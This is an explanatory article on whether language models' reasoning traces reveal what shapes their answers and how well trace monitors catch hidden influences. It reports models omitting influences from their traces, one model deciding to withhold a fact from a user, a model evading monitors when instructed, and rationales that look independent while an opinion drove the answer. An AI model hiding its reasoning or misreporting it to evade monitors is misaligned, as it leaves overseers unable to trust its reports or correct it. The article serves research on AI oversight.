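Models often discussed the instruction in their traces while following it, so the monitor could detect its influence. A casual remark could change the answer without being discussed in the trace. In the multiple-choice test, the implicit influence was the position of the correct answers in earlier examples. The monitor detected it in 75% of cases for the seventh model, Grok 3 Mini. Across all seven models, the gap between explicit and implicit influences was 41 percentage points. The library test shows that an implicit influence can also be almost entirely visible.

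The last column, perhaps the most worrying for developers, shows results with added instructions of the kind a developer might use to keep irrelevant details from affecting a model. For everyday choices, these instructions did more to stop models from mentioning the details than from acting on them. The details still changed nearly as many answers, but the monitor caught their influence only 5% of the time.

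The monitor agreed with human judgements in 88% of the 120 cases that people checked. For the three Claude models, it could read only trace summaries, which may have left out some mentions. Neither this study nor Young's compared incomplete traces with wholly invented ones.

### Omission without intent

An incomplete trace isn't necessarily deceptive. A person who books the Grand may sincerely believe that the walk decided it, and a model may likewise fail to mention an influence on its answer. Another model might leave out the same influence on purpose and produce an identical trace.

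Young suggests that training may explain much of the omission. Developers often reward a model for correct answers without grading the trace, so it may learn to give tidy answers that leave out how it reached them. The study didn't test this hypothesis. There were also some signs of deliberate omission. One model wrote in its thinking text that it would not tell the user that an option was false, "to avoid confusion", though it wasn't clearly trying to deceive.

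Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured what such training does to small models. They cut a trace off after each token and made the model answer immediately. They compared the probability of its final answer at every cut with the probability after the full trace. If the two are nearly equal at every cut, the model had effectively settled on its answer before writing the trace.

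After training that rewarded only correct answers, the trace had less influence on the answer in 19 of 40 tasks. Its influence rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. The problem seems fixable, at least in small models. When the researchers also rewarded traces for influencing the answer and for being clear enough that another model could recover the answer from them, the traces improved in both respects without any loss of accuracy.

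A trace can also go wrong when nothing rewards concealment. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on artificial word problems where a program can check every step. The training data contained only valid traces, for problems with up to 15 operations. The researchers then tested the model on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share |
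|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

Just over half of the 750 invalid traces passed every check of format and arithmetic. The program caught these only by comparing them with the problem, and nearly all of them had used the wrong quantity in some step. The answer can still be right if, for example, the wrong quantity happens to equal the right one. Such coincidences are more common here than in ordinary arithmetic because every quantity is a whole number from 0 to 22.

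The study shows that a correct answer and tidy arithmetic are weak evidence of a sound trace on problems harder than those in training. It doesn't measure faithfulness. The flaws in these traces are wrong steps, not missing influences, and a model that used the wrong quantity and wrote that it did would have produced a faithful trace of a bad argument.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces from unrelated problems, the closest these studies come to complete fabrication. One such model still solved 82% of problems with up to 15 operations, mostly the short ones, while writing traces unrelated to the problems. The program rejected all of these traces and all of the partly wrong ones, so the experiment can't show which kind would fool a weaker checker more often.

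In another test, a model was trained on traces in which about the first 30% of the sentences had been scrambled into nonsense. It learned to write similar nonsense but solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model that wrote no trace. Text that a reader can't follow can therefore still help a model reach an answer.

### The case for monitoring traces

Optimists can accept most of this because a monitor needs only enough evidence of serious misconduct, not a complete account of every answer. A model can do only limited computation before it has to write something down, so a long or difficult plan should appear in the text even if a slight preference for one hotel doesn't.

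Duzan and Stickland found some support for this. They replaced single facts with chains of linked facts scattered through the prompt, so that a model had to work through several steps before the detail could affect its choice. For the details they could convert this way, the monitor detected implicit influence on everyday choices in 51% of cases, up from 12%. Six links were enough to make most models write out their reasoning, but the strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, needed 15.

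Broader tests have given better results than these. Researchers often score a monitor by multiplying its detection rate by the share of innocent cases it correctly passes, so one that catches 87% of misconduct with a 13% false alarm rate scores about 0.76. Duzan and Stickland cite a large 2025 set of tests in which frontier models scored roughly 0.7 to 0.8, which supports the view that most are fairly monitorable. In their own study, the scores for implicit influences were 0.16 for everyday choices, 0.18 for multiple-choice questions, 0.49 for ratings and 0.81 for software libraries.

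The newest detailed measurements are mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that monitors still do substantially better when they can read the trace than when they see only actions and final answers. But Astra's traces were harder to monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most trace lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly so. The difference narrowed when both models wrote long traces.

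In two of the tests, the difference remained even in long traces. One used health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". But Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did. Young's study usually found the reverse, with the thinking text revealing more than the answer. A monitor that reads only one of the two can therefore miss evidence in the other.

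When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, Astra evaded monitors more often than Sol did, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra could hide its reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. This supports the optimists' argument that tasks too hard to do without written reasoning will leave evidence in the trace.

However, models can do more and more without writing down their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the length of mathematics problems that Astra could solve half the time without written reasoning. The system card gives the result as 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warns that the figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training, and it didn't test whether Astra evades monitors.

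Other developers report similar difficulties. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though its traces remain legible and informative. Developers use different tests, so their results don't show whose models are easiest to monitor. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders access to the raw traces and enough detail about each model's design to check whether the model still needs written reasoning for complex tasks.
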